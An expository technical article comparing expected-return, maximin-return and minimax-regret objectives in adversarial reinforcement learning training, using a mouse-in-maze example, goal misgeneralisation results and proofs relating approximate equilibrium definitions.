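# Exact and approximate minimax objectives in adversarial training of reinforcement learning policies

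## Minimax training objectives and where approximation enters

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. In adversarial training, a second optimiser, the adversary, sets the conditions under which the policy acts to make it do badly. The aim is a policy that still performs when conditions turn against it, such as one for a walking robot that learns on carpet and later has to cross ice. This is a minimax problem, which means finding the policy with the best result in the worst case. Nobody solves it exactly outside small problems. Training instead produces a roughly optimal policy against a roughly worst-case adversary, and how well that policy handles the true worst case depends heavily on how close both approximations are.

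### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In most mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise.

The *policy* π is the rule the mouse uses to pick an action from what it observes, and in practice it is usually a neural network. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. Each extra step multiplies the reward by a constant factor slightly below 1, so reaching the cheese sooner gives a higher return. Returns in this example lie between 0 and 1. A *level* is one fully specified maze, including its walls, the starting square and the position of the cheese.

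Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return over them. Researchers call the procedure *domain randomisation* and the quantity it pursues the *expected-return objective*. Adversarial training hands the choice of conditions to an adversary, which needs something to optimise in its turn. It can push the policy's return down, or it can push its *regret* up. The regret of a policy in a level is the best return any policy could get there, minus the return that this policy gets. Suppose the mouse always runs to the top-left corner and stays there:

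| Level | Best achievable return | Return of the corner-running policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-left corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese at the far end of the maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy's return is 0 in both the far-end maze and the walled-off maze, so an adversary that minimises return does not distinguish between them. An adversary that maximises regret has to choose the far-end maze, because it is the only one of the two where a better policy would have earned a higher return.

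### The exact problem

Write V(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π when the adversary follows strategy ν. The exact problem is

max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν).

The expression is evaluated from the inside out. The *inner problem* is to find the adversary strategy that minimises the return of a fixed policy; that strategy is the adversary's *best response*. The *outer problem* is to choose the policy with the highest return against the adversary's best response to it. This objective is *maximin return*. Replacing return with regret G swaps the min and max, giving min over π of max over ν of G(π, ν), or *minimax regret*. Many authors call both objectives "minimax", which is harmless when the quantity to minimise is negative return. Minimising regret is a different objective, because regret measures return against a benchmark that varies from level to level.

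The order of maximisation and minimisation matters. Suppose a mouse cannot see the cheese and has time to search only one of two arms, with a return of 1 for the correct arm. The mouse gets 0 if it must commit to an arm before the adversary places the cheese, and 1 if the adversary places the cheese first and the mouse plays its best response. Max-min is therefore 0 and min-max is 1. In general, max-min never exceeds min-max. The two values become equal here if both sides can randomise, because a mouse that tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 on average wherever the cheese is, and an adversary that tosses a fair coin limits any mouse to an average of 1/2.

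The two coin tosses form an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) points out that finding an equilibrium is enough to find the most robust policy. But it is more than the task requires, because an equilibrium also requires the adversary to be unexploitable. In the two-armed maze, always putting the cheese on the left is a best response to the coin-tossing mouse, and the mouse's guarantee of 1/2 still holds. However, this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because a mouse that knew the cheese was always on the left would go left every time.

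### Three kinds of adversary

In the maze example, the adversary chooses a maze, or a distribution over mazes, before the episode begins and does not act during it. Against a fixed policy, a distribution is no better for the adversary than the single worst maze, because the policy's average loss cannot exceed its loss on that maze. A distribution becomes useful when the policy is chosen in response to it, as in the two-armed maze.

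Another adversary corrupts what the policy observes. In the formulation of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the adversary shows the policy a state from an allowed set B(s) in place of the true state s. The policy acts on this false reading, but the environment still transitions from s. A common choice for B(s) is every reading within a fixed radius of s. For instance, the mouse might misjudge its own position by one square. The follow-up work *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) restates that an optimal stationary policy, one that applies the same rule at every step, may not exist under this adversary. The exact problem may therefore have no solution among the policies that people ordinarily train, however much computing power is available.

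The adversary can also be an opponent, an agent that takes its own actions in the same environment. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who cannot reach an air traffic control system directly but can interfere with its radar by flying a commercial drone. Earlier attackers of this type beat strong agents trained by self-play, using less than 3% as many training steps. Liu and colleagues add a limit on the attacker's control by having the hijacked agent follow the attacker with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise behave as usual. They measure a policy by its *exploitability*, the negative of its return under the worst such attack, so minimising exploitability is equivalent to the outer problem.

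### Origins

The idea of regret came from statistics. Abraham Wald had proposed that when nobody can assign probabilities to the states of the world, one should choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage (1972; first published 1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, applies this rule to the shortfall from the best act available in each state. Savage called this shortfall "loss" and found "regret" too emotionally charged, but "regret" became the standard name. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace their objective to Savage's 1951 article, *The Theory of Statistical Decision*.

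Savage argues for the change with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury that costs 10 if it is defective. Anyone who minimises the worst expected cost buys the new ladder, even after the old one passes a test, because relying on a test that could pass a defective ladder raises the worst expected cost above 1. Savage thought this absurd. Minimising the worst expected regret makes the test useful. Without a test, the best choice is to use the old ladder with probability 2/11, which limits the worst expected regret to about 1.6. Following a test that errs one time in twenty in either direction lowers it to 0.45. But Savage found the regret rule persuasive mainly when the minimax regret is small compared with what the other serious options put at risk, and in his 1971 preface he listed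 minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

A worst-case theory for sequential problems appeared in the early 2000s. A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Those probabilities usually come from data, and small errors in them can spoil the resulting policy. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each distribution with a set of plausible ones and values a policy at its minimum expected reward over the sets, as if an adversary chose the distributions after seeing the policy. This problem can be solved exactly under a condition called *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action at one moment does not restrict its choices anywhere else. One can then work backward from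 the last step, giving each state the value of the action that does best against the worst distribution in its set, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Iyengar warns that this adversary is not always a suitable model. For example, if the adversary must fix a whole maze in advance, hidden from the mouse that will run it, it cannot choose independently at each step, and the step-by-step recursion no longer applies.

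Nilim and El Ghaoui independently reached similar results in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short companion to their 2005 journal article. They describe a game between a controller and "nature", and prove that in their setting it makes no difference which side moves first. Their algorithm solves the inner problem at each of N stages to within ε/N, so the errors add up to at most ε and the final policy is within ε of the true optimum. The extra computation over the ordinary method grows only with the logarithm of N/ε. They also approximate the game itself. The version in which nature fixes the probabilities once appeared hard to solve, so they solved the version in which nature may change them at every step. This gives nature more power than it has, which makes the resulting worst-case figure conservative.

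This kind of accounting is infeasible for neural-network policies. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) sought to train simulated robots to cope with friction and masses absent from their training. Because it is infeasible to list every way a simulator can differ from reality, they modelled the differences as forces and trained a second network to apply those forces where they did the most harm. They formulated the task as a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, but did not compute the equilibrium because the known exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions. Their algorithm, RARL, instead alternates between improving the policy and improving the adversary. They trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, RARL reached a higher average reward than the same learning method without an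 adversary, even in runs without disturbances. These results are good evidence that adversarial training can help, but they do not measure how close the policies came to the equilibrium.

### Where practice departs from the exact problem

Five departures recur in work after RARL, and one training run can easily contain all of them.

Training produces a policy that is only *near-optimal*, within a tolerance ε of the best value of its objective. Policies within this tolerance can behave differently. If one maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return, so at ε = 0.01 it counts as near-optimal, as does a mouse that looks for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this outcome as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays capable in new situations but acts as if it pursued a proxy goal, here reaching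 the corner.

The adversary is also only approximately worst-case. If it settles on a maze where the policy's regret is 0.7 while another maze would give 0.8, it falls short of the worst case by 0.1. The tolerance for this shortfall is written η when the adversary responds to each policy separately, and δ when the policy and adversary together form an approximate equilibrium. For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues find that the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's shortfall, but that shortfall is hard to determine. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tests each finished policy by training new adversaries against it from ten random seeds, but the same imperfect kind of optimisation produces them all.

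The adversary often has no direct access to the quantity it should attack. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in a level, which is rarely available, so one estimator in the maze experiments uses the highest return the mouse has achieved in that level. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a difficult maze, the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret may be close to 1. For observation errors, the usual approach is to optimise a *surrogate*, such as a bound on the possible damage that is easier to compute than the damage itself. An error in the estimate or surrogate differs in kind from a loose tolerance, because a more powerful adversary may exploit the error more thoroughly.

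Designers also narrow the set of adversaries. RARL's adversary for the one-legged hopping robot can only push on its foot, and some adversaries that choose levels can only replay mazes already produced by random sampling. A narrowed adversary understates the danger, whereas Nilim and El Ghaoui's enlarged version of nature overstates it, so a policy that withstands every permitted push is not guaranteed to withstand others. Some limit still makes sense. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task, which leaves nothing to learn.

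Finally, gradient training stops at a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, even if a better policy exists elsewhere. Suppose the cheese lies beyond two turns, which the mouse takes correctly with independent probabilities p and q, and ignore discounting. The return is then p times q. At p = q = 0, a small change in either probability alone leaves the return at 0, so the gradient is zero and training stops, although a return of 1 is available. When two networks are learning, training may not settle at all. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can converge faster than the policy it attacks, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. Liu and colleagues find that the usual schemes can fail to converge whether the two sides learn alternately or simultaneously. They argue that a general-purpose equilibrium solver would not solve this,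 because even a local equilibrium is computationally hard to find for problems of this kind.

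## Choosing the objective: average return, worst-case return or worst-case regret

The same policy can be optimal for average return, worst-case return and worst-case regret. Training seldom finds that policy, and near-optimal policies differ sharply from one objective to another.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, treat each objective as a rule for picking levels in response to a policy. They link domain randomisation, which ignores the policy, to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. Maximin return picks the level with the lowest return, and minimax regret gives special weight to the level with the highest regret. They also prove that, in a finite setting with deterministic policies, almost any reasonable ranking of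 policies is a ranking by average return under some rule of this kind. The ranking only has to place one policy above another if its worst outcome beats the other's best, and treat two policies as equal if both are certain to produce the same outcome. Choosing an objective is therefore much the same as choosing which levels the policy will train on.

### Exact optima when the policy sees the level

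Suppose there are finitely many levels, the policy observes which level it is in, and the training distribution Λ gives every level positive probability. V(π, θ) is the return of policy π in level θ, V*(θ) is the highest return any policy gets in that level, and G(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ) is the regret.

What such a policy does in one maze places no limit on what it does in another. One can therefore take the best policy for each level and join them into a single policy π*, which looks up the level and then acts as that level's specialist. Its return is V*(θ) everywhere, so no policy has a higher average return. Any other policy π falls short of the best average by

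Σ Λ(θ) V*(θ) − Σ Λ(θ) V(π, θ) = Σ Λ(θ) G(π, θ),

which is the average regret of π. Regret is never negative and every Λ(θ) is positive, so the shortfall is zero only if π has zero regret in every level.

Minimax regret leads to the same condition. Since π* has zero regret in every level, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, and a policy attains it only if it also has zero regret in every level. Expected return and minimax regret therefore have the same set of exactly optimal policies, provided every level has positive probability, however small. If a level has probability zero, only minimax regret constrains the policy there.

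Maximin return has a larger set of optima. Let v be the lowest value of V*(θ), the best return available in the least rewarding level. No policy can guarantee more than v, because it may face that level, and π* guarantees exactly v. A policy is therefore optimal for maximin return if and only if it gets at least v in every level. If the best returns are 0.9 in the corner maze and 0.8 in the far-end maze, v is 0.8, and an optimal policy may score 0.1 below the best return in the corner maze. If the level space also includes a maze where walls block all access to the cheese, v drops to 0 and every policy is optimal, including one that never moves the mouse.

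Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem about deployment. For each level θ, let c(θ, v) be the lowest return that is at least v and that some policy gets in θ. They construct a policy that plays optimally in the adversary's worst levels and gets only c(θ, v) everywhere else. This policy is optimal for maximin return, but its return in deployment is the average of c(θ, v) over the deployment levels. A policy that randomises can reach any return between the lowest and the highest available in a level, so c(θ, v) equals v unless even the worst policy gets more than v. Even with perfect optimisation and a perfect adversary, training may therefore produce a policy that ignores the cheese in every maze where it could have reached it.

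### Unsolvable levels in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin training in their maze and in a second environment, where the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. They took three adversaries designed to maximise regret, each of which keeps a store of levels for training, and replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the policy's latest average return. The stores quickly filled with levels in which the policy earned nothing. In the maze, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training distributions. Random generation produces far fewer: about 18% of mazes with the cheese in the corner, where walls block it more easily, and about 7% of mazes with the cheese anywhere. The unsolvable share of the store fell to around 50% as mazes with the cheese away from the corner became more common in the training distribution. (The appendix gives this figure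 for α = 0, where α is the share of those mazes, but the same sentence describes a fall as the share rises, so the intended value is almost certainly α = 1.)

The trained policies did badly even in ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect the main cause was a lack of reward to learn from. Even a solvable maze can leave the mouse without reward if it never reaches the cheese by chance. Maximin training thus has two separate problems. Useless policies may be optimal, and the adversary may remove the reward signal any policy needs to improve.

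Dennis and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a simulated hopping robot. They let an adversary apply extra torque to the robot's joints, and raised the torque limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. Once the return-minimising adversary had full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task feasible. Designers can make maximin return usable by excluding impossible conditions, much as Pinto and colleagues limited the forces in RARL, but they must know in advance which conditions are impossible.

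### When no single policy is best in every level

The agreement between expected return and minimax regret depends on combining the specialists into one policy. That may be impossible if the policy cannot observe which level it is in, or if the designer has only a few candidate policies to choose from. The exact optima can then differ.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. The conditions are that such a policy exists, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has regret no larger than the spread within a class, which is less than the gap, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable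 level has regret at least as large as the gap. An approximate solution can therefore be enough, since any policy whose worst-case regret is below the gap must succeed in every solvable level.

In one of their counterexamples, policy A scores 0 in both of two levels, and policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin return selects A because its worst score is higher, even though only B succeeds in either level. In another, one policy succeeds in all five levels with a score of 75 in each, and five alternatives average 80 across the levels but none succeeds in all five. Under any distribution over the levels, at least one alternative averages 80 or more, so the expected-return objective never selects the policy that always succeeds.

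Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the same choice in supervised learning, where a model makes predictions and pays a loss for its errors. In their example, one source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner must estimate the mean with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, without knowing which source it will face, and pays the squared error:

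| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Every estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the random source. This unavoidable noise dominates the worst-case loss, just as unsolvable mazes dominate maximin return. Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant source by 0.21. Regret subtracts the unavoidable loss, so minimising the worst-case regret selects 0.3.

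Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where worst-case loss is arguably the better guide. Predictor X has a loss of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another. Predictor Y has a loss very slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third predictor has losses of 0 and 1, so the benchmark for regret on the first distribution is 0. The worst regret is then 0.5 for X and slightly more for Y. Minimax regret therefore selects X, although its loss is 0.5 higher than Y's on the second distribution and only very slightly lower on the first. Minimising the worst loss selects Y. The two objectives disagree because only the third predictor, which does badly on the second distribution, reaches the benchmark on the first. Minimax regret is therefore easiest to defend when one policy can come close to the best return in every level, as it can when the policy sees the level and has enough capacity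 to use that information.

### Levels that separate the true goal from a proxy

Even for a policy that observes the level, expected return and minimax regret no longer agree once training is only approximate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this with two reward functions, one for the true goal and one for a proxy goal. In the maze, the proxy function gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches the top-left corner.

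A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C, where C is zero or positive. Training in a non-distinguishing level therefore gives no incentive to abandon the proxy.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both places, the maze is normally distinguishing, because a policy can satisfy the proxy by going to the corner and staying there. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is equally good at the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the maze is also distinguishing. A maze with unreachable cheese is always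 non-distinguishing, because every policy gets a true return of 0. When C is above 0, some levels fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy loses some true return but never more than C.

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the training distribution puts a share α of its probability on C-distinguishing levels, the deployment distribution puts a larger share β on them, and both put the rest on non-distinguishing levels. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the mouse example, the cheese is then rarely away from the corner in training but almost always is in deployment.

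### What near-optimality allows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem concerns expected return. Suppose returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1, and α is at most ε. Then some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

The proof constructs the policy level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, it uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than C of the true return. In each non-distinguishing level, it uses any policy that is optimal for the proxy, which by definition loses nothing. In training, the policy loses at most 1 in a share α of levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss exceeds βC.

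If α exceeds ε, a policy that fails in every distinguishing level may no longer be near-optimal, but a policy with smaller failures still can be. No single loss exceeds 1, so a near-optimal policy can lose all its return in any set of levels whose combined training probability is at most ε. For example, if α is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, it could fail completely in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, weighted by training probability.

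By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, the minimax regret, also has an average return within ε of the best under any deployment distribution over the same levels. When the policy sees the level, the minimax regret is 0, so such a policy has regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret is then also at most ε however deployment weights the levels, and by the identity above, average regret equals the shortfall in average return.

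This bound does not depend on α, β or C, and the designer does not need to know what the proxy is. The bound limits the return lost by pursuing a proxy, but a near-optimal policy may still follow the proxy wherever doing so loses no more than ε. It may even ignore a level if the best return there is below ε, which could happen under heavy discounting. In the maze experiments, the discount factor is 0.999 and episodes last at most 128 steps, so reaching the cheese gives a return of at least about 0.88 in any solvable maze. With a tolerance of 0.02, a near-optimal policy therefore cannot ignore the cheese.

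Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best return under every distribution over the levels, its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. These distributions include those that consist of a single level, so the policy's regret must be at most ε in every level. Near-optimality for minimax regret is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a guarantee against every shift inside the level space. Another training method may well find such a policy, but a designer who cares about only one deployment distribution does not need so strong a guarantee.

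### A rare level at one per cent

Suppose training contains two levels. The common one has the cheese in the corner and probability 0.99, and the rare one has it elsewhere and probability 0.01. Thus α = 0.01. Let the best return be 1 in both, and let ε = 0.02. Three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Return in the common level | Return in the rare level | Average return in training | Worst return | Worst regret |
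|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes slightly too long to reach the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All three policies are within 0.02 of the best average return. The corner-running policy loses 0.01 in training and the slow policy loses 0.02, so a designer comparing average returns would prefer the corner-running policy to the slow one. If deployment consists entirely of the rare level, the corner-running policy loses all of the return, while the slow policy still loses only 0.02. The tolerance for minimax regret excludes the corner-running policy and allows the other two. Maximin return would also exclude it here, but adding one unsolvable maze would reduce every worst return in the table to 0 and leave the worst regrets unchanged.

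Near-optimal average return does limit regret in a level that is common enough. Let p be the training probability of level θ. The average regret is at most ε, and level θ alone contributes p × G(π, θ) to it. Since no other level contributes a negative amount,

G(π, θ) ≤ ε / p.

At ε = 0.02 and p = 0.01, this cap is 2, which has no effect because regret cannot exceed 1. For a level with probability 0.1, the cap is 0.2. Limiting regret to 0.02 in the level with probability 0.01 through average return alone would require a tolerance of 0.0002, a hundred times tighter. No lower cap holds in general, because a policy may incur its entire permitted loss in one level if the best return there is at least ε/p.

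In a realistic level space, the cap is almost useless for an individual level. A 13-by-13 grid like the one in the maze experiments has 2^169 possible arrangements of open squares and walls, so most mazes have a negligible probability. But by the same reasoning, the average regret across all distinguishing levels, weighted as in training, is at most ε/α.

The cap also applies to a whole deployment distribution. If no level is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, average regret in deployment is at most Bε. Agarwal and Zhang use the same ratio to show how rarity affects a learner that minimises worst-case regret from a fixed sample. With n training examples, their bound on the learner's worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable value by a term proportional to B/√n. Changing the objective therefore does not remove the difficulty of learning rare cases when the learner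 has to wait for them to appear in the data. An adversary that can generate rare levels at will avoids much of this difficulty.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two practical assumptions, one of which is that rare levels can be generated, so the policy can train in a distinguishing level once the adversary identifies it, for example in a simulator or a learned world model. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, a regret-maximising adversary cannot find one, and the theorem gives no guarantee for levels outside the level space.

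They also assume that the reward correctly represents the true goal in distinguishing levels. This is a demanding condition because designers are most likely to make mistakes in situations they seldom think about. Suppose the reward is wrong in only one unusual maze. Average return gives that maze little weight, but minimax regret requires near-optimal behaviour there under the faulty reward.

The minimax regret theorem also assumes an adversary that maximizes regret exactly and a policy that observes the level. If the level is hidden, there can be additional regret that no policy can avoid.

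The theorem on expected return proves only that a near-optimal policy pursuing the proxy exists, not that training will find it. Many policies lie within the tolerance, and which one emerges depends on the network, the observations and the optimiser. In a variant where the cheese usually sits on a dish, policies trained with domain randomisation pursued the dish far more often when the observations encoded its position several times, even though the levels and goals were the same. Domain randomisation did fail in the maze experiments when distinguishing levels were rare enough, so training can find such a policy. But the condition α ≤ ε does not predict that it will, and nobody can determine ε from an ordinary training run.

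### When the adversary is a partner

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so a partner trained to minimise the other player's return can easily do so by ruining the game for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*. In their example, the first player chooses A or B and the partner chooses C, D or E. C goes well with A, and D goes well with B, but E gives both players −1 whatever the first player does. A return-minimising partner always chooses E. The first player then has nothing to learn, because A and B are equally bad against E, just as all policies do equally badly in the maze with unreachable cheese.

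Using regret as the objective prevents this attack, because no reply to E does better than any other. But unlike a maze, a partner can treat different players differently. PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by comparing the policy in training with a second policy allied with the adversary. Lauffer and colleagues point out that an adversarial partner can exploit this by sabotaging the game only when it plays with the policy in training. The estimated regret is then high even though the policy in training has no weakness to correct.

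Lauffer and colleagues instead restrict the adversary to *rational* policies. A policy is rational in their sense if it is a best response to at least one policy that the other player could adopt. The adversary's problem becomes

minimise the first player's return over π, subject to π being a best response to some policy π′.

E is never a best response, so the restriction excludes it. If the first player always chooses A, the adversary can still choose D, which would be the right choice against B. The first player can learn from this attack, because choosing B more often would raise its return. At the equilibrium of the restricted game, the first player mixes A and B equally and gets at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, since minimising the opponent's return is the same as maximising one's own. A rational adversary can also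 still be hostile in other games. In the game of chicken, where two players lose heavily if neither gives way, refusing to give way is a best response to a cautious opponent, so a rational adversary still refuses.

This restriction is hard to impose directly on a neural network. Lauffer and colleagues propose *rational policy gradient*, which adds another agent, the *manipulator*. The adversary trains to maximise its own reward in a separate copy of the game, with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator is trained to behave so that the adversary learns habits that hurt the first player in the real game. The method calculates how a change in the manipulator's policy would alter the adversary's next learning steps, and updates the manipulator by following the gradient through those steps. The adversary also plays a small share of its games with the first player. Otherwise, the manipulator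 could succeed merely by training the adversary in situations so unlike the real game that the adversary plays the real game badly.

They tested the method in a game where two agents collect coins, cannot see each other's position, and score when their coins match in colour. Each finished policy then faced new adversaries. An unrestricted attacker reduced every policy to 0 by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about their relative strengths. Rational attackers did separate them:

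| Training method | Return at the end of training | Return under a rational attack that minimises return | Return under a rational attack that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, without an adversary | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with a rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

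The self-play policy seems safe under the return-minimising attack and fragile under the regret-maximising one. Lauffer and colleagues report that the return-minimising attack found weaknesses inconsistently, so a high score against it is weak evidence of robustness. It did find a severe weakness in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen. A policy that scored 240 in self-play scored 4.6 with a rational adversary, because the policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other and the adversary went counterclockwise.

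The method is not guaranteed to converge to rational policies, and its gradients are noisy enough to require large batches. Adding manipulators also made one of the algorithms about three times slower. Another limitation is that the definition of rationality requires an exact best response. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' example games, a partner gets 1 by choosing E whatever the first player does, and 0.9 by choosing C if the first player chooses A. C is never quite the best choice, so no rational adversary plays it. A first player that always chooses B therefore does perfectly against every rational partner, but gets 0 with a partner that chooses C.

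## Three ways to relax the minimax problem and what each guarantees

Minimax regret's guarantee against every shift in the level distribution assumes that the adversary always finds the worst level, but real adversaries often miss it. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define near-optimality for minimax regret in three ways, two of which allow for error by the adversary as well as the policy. The three definitions agree when neither makes any error. Otherwise, they give different bounds, and a designer has to know different things about the adversary to use each one.

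### The definitions

The adversary picks a distribution Λ over levels, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret of policy π over that distribution. The worst-case regret of the policy is

W(π) = max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

and W* is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy achieves. If the policy sees which level it is in, W* is 0.

The *exact-adversary* definition allows errors only in the policy. A policy belongs to the set Exact(ε) if

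W(π) ≤ W* + ε.

A mouse that sees the maze and has a regret of 0.02 in its worst maze belongs to Exact(0.02), whatever training method produced it.

The *equilibrium* definition treats training as a game in which both sides choose at once. A policy π and a distribution Λ form an approximate equilibrium if

G(π, Λ) ≤ min over π′ of G(π′, Λ) + ε, and

G(π, Λ) ≥ W(π) − δ.

The first condition means that no other policy would lower the average regret on these levels by more than ε. The second means that no other distribution would raise this policy's average regret by more than δ. The set Equil(ε, δ) contains every policy that satisfies both conditions with at least one distribution.

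The *response-rule* definition has the two sides move in turn. The policy comes first, and the adversary answers it according to a fixed rule λ, which assigns a distribution λ(π) to each policy. The rule must come within η of the worst case for every policy:

G(π, λ(π)) ≥ W(π) − η for all π.

A policy belongs to Rule(ε, λ) if it is within ε of the best result available against an adversary that follows this rule:

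G(π, λ(π)) ≤ min over π′ of G(π′, λ(π′)) + ε.

For example, an adversary can repeat its search for bad mazes each time the mouse changes its behaviour. The mouse is then judged on the mazes found for it, and a different mouse would face different mazes.

The adversary's tolerance δ applies only to the policy in the equilibrium, whereas its tolerance η applies to every possible policy, including ones that training never visits. When the policy sees the level, both minima are 0, so both definitions require the policy's average regret on the adversary's levels to be at most ε.

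### Containments between the three sets

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that each set lies inside each of the others once the tolerances are loosened by the right amount:

Equil(ε, δ) ⊆ Exact(ε + δ), and Exact(ε) ⊆ Equil(ε, ε)

Rule(ε, λ) ⊆ Exact(ε + η), and Exact(ε) ⊆ Rule(ε + η, λ)

Equil(ε, δ) ⊆ Rule(ε + δ + η, λ), and Rule(ε, λ) ⊆ Equil(ε + η, ε + η)

The two containments that lead into the exact-adversary set matter most, because they turn a statement about an imperfect adversary into one about the true worst case. To prove the one for equilibria, take a policy π in Equil(ε, δ) and a distribution Λ that forms an approximate equilibrium with it. Then

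W(π) ≤ G(π, Λ) + δ, because Λ is within δ of the worst distribution for π;

≤ min over π′ of G(π′, Λ) + ε + δ, because π is within ε of the best policy against Λ;

≤ min over π′ of W(π′) + ε + δ, because no policy has more regret under Λ than in its own worst case;

= W* + ε + δ.

This is the condition for belonging to Exact(ε + δ).

The proof for response rules has the same shape. For a policy π in Rule(ε, λ),

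W(π) ≤ G(π, λ(π)) + η, because the rule comes within η of the worst case for π;

≤ min over π′ of G(π′, λ(π′)) + ε + η, because π is within ε of the best result against the rule;

≤ min over π′ of W(π′) + ε + η, because the rule's answer to a policy is never worse for it than the worst case;

= W* + ε + η.

This proof uses η only in its first line, and only for the final trained policy. The guarantee therefore holds even if the adversary failed badly against earlier policies, provided it comes close to the worst case for the final one. The reverse containment, from Exact(ε) into Rule(ε + η, λ), requires η to hold for other policies too. If some poor policy's regret under the rule were far below its worst-case regret, that policy could get the best result under the rule, and a policy with low worst-case regret might look bad by comparison.

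Showing that a policy from Exact(ε) belongs to an approximate equilibrium requires finding a distribution to pair with it. When the policy sees the level, any distribution works, because the policy's regret is at most ε in every level. The policy is therefore within ε of zero regret, and no distribution can raise its regret above ε. The general proof requires max-min to equal min-max, an equality that can fail in larger games. The containments between Exact and Rule do not depend on that equality.

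The remaining two containments follow from chaining the earlier ones. A policy in Equil(ε, δ) belongs to Exact(ε + δ), and therefore to Rule(ε + δ + η, λ). A policy in Rule(ε, λ) belongs to Exact(ε + η), and therefore to Equil(ε + η, ε + η).

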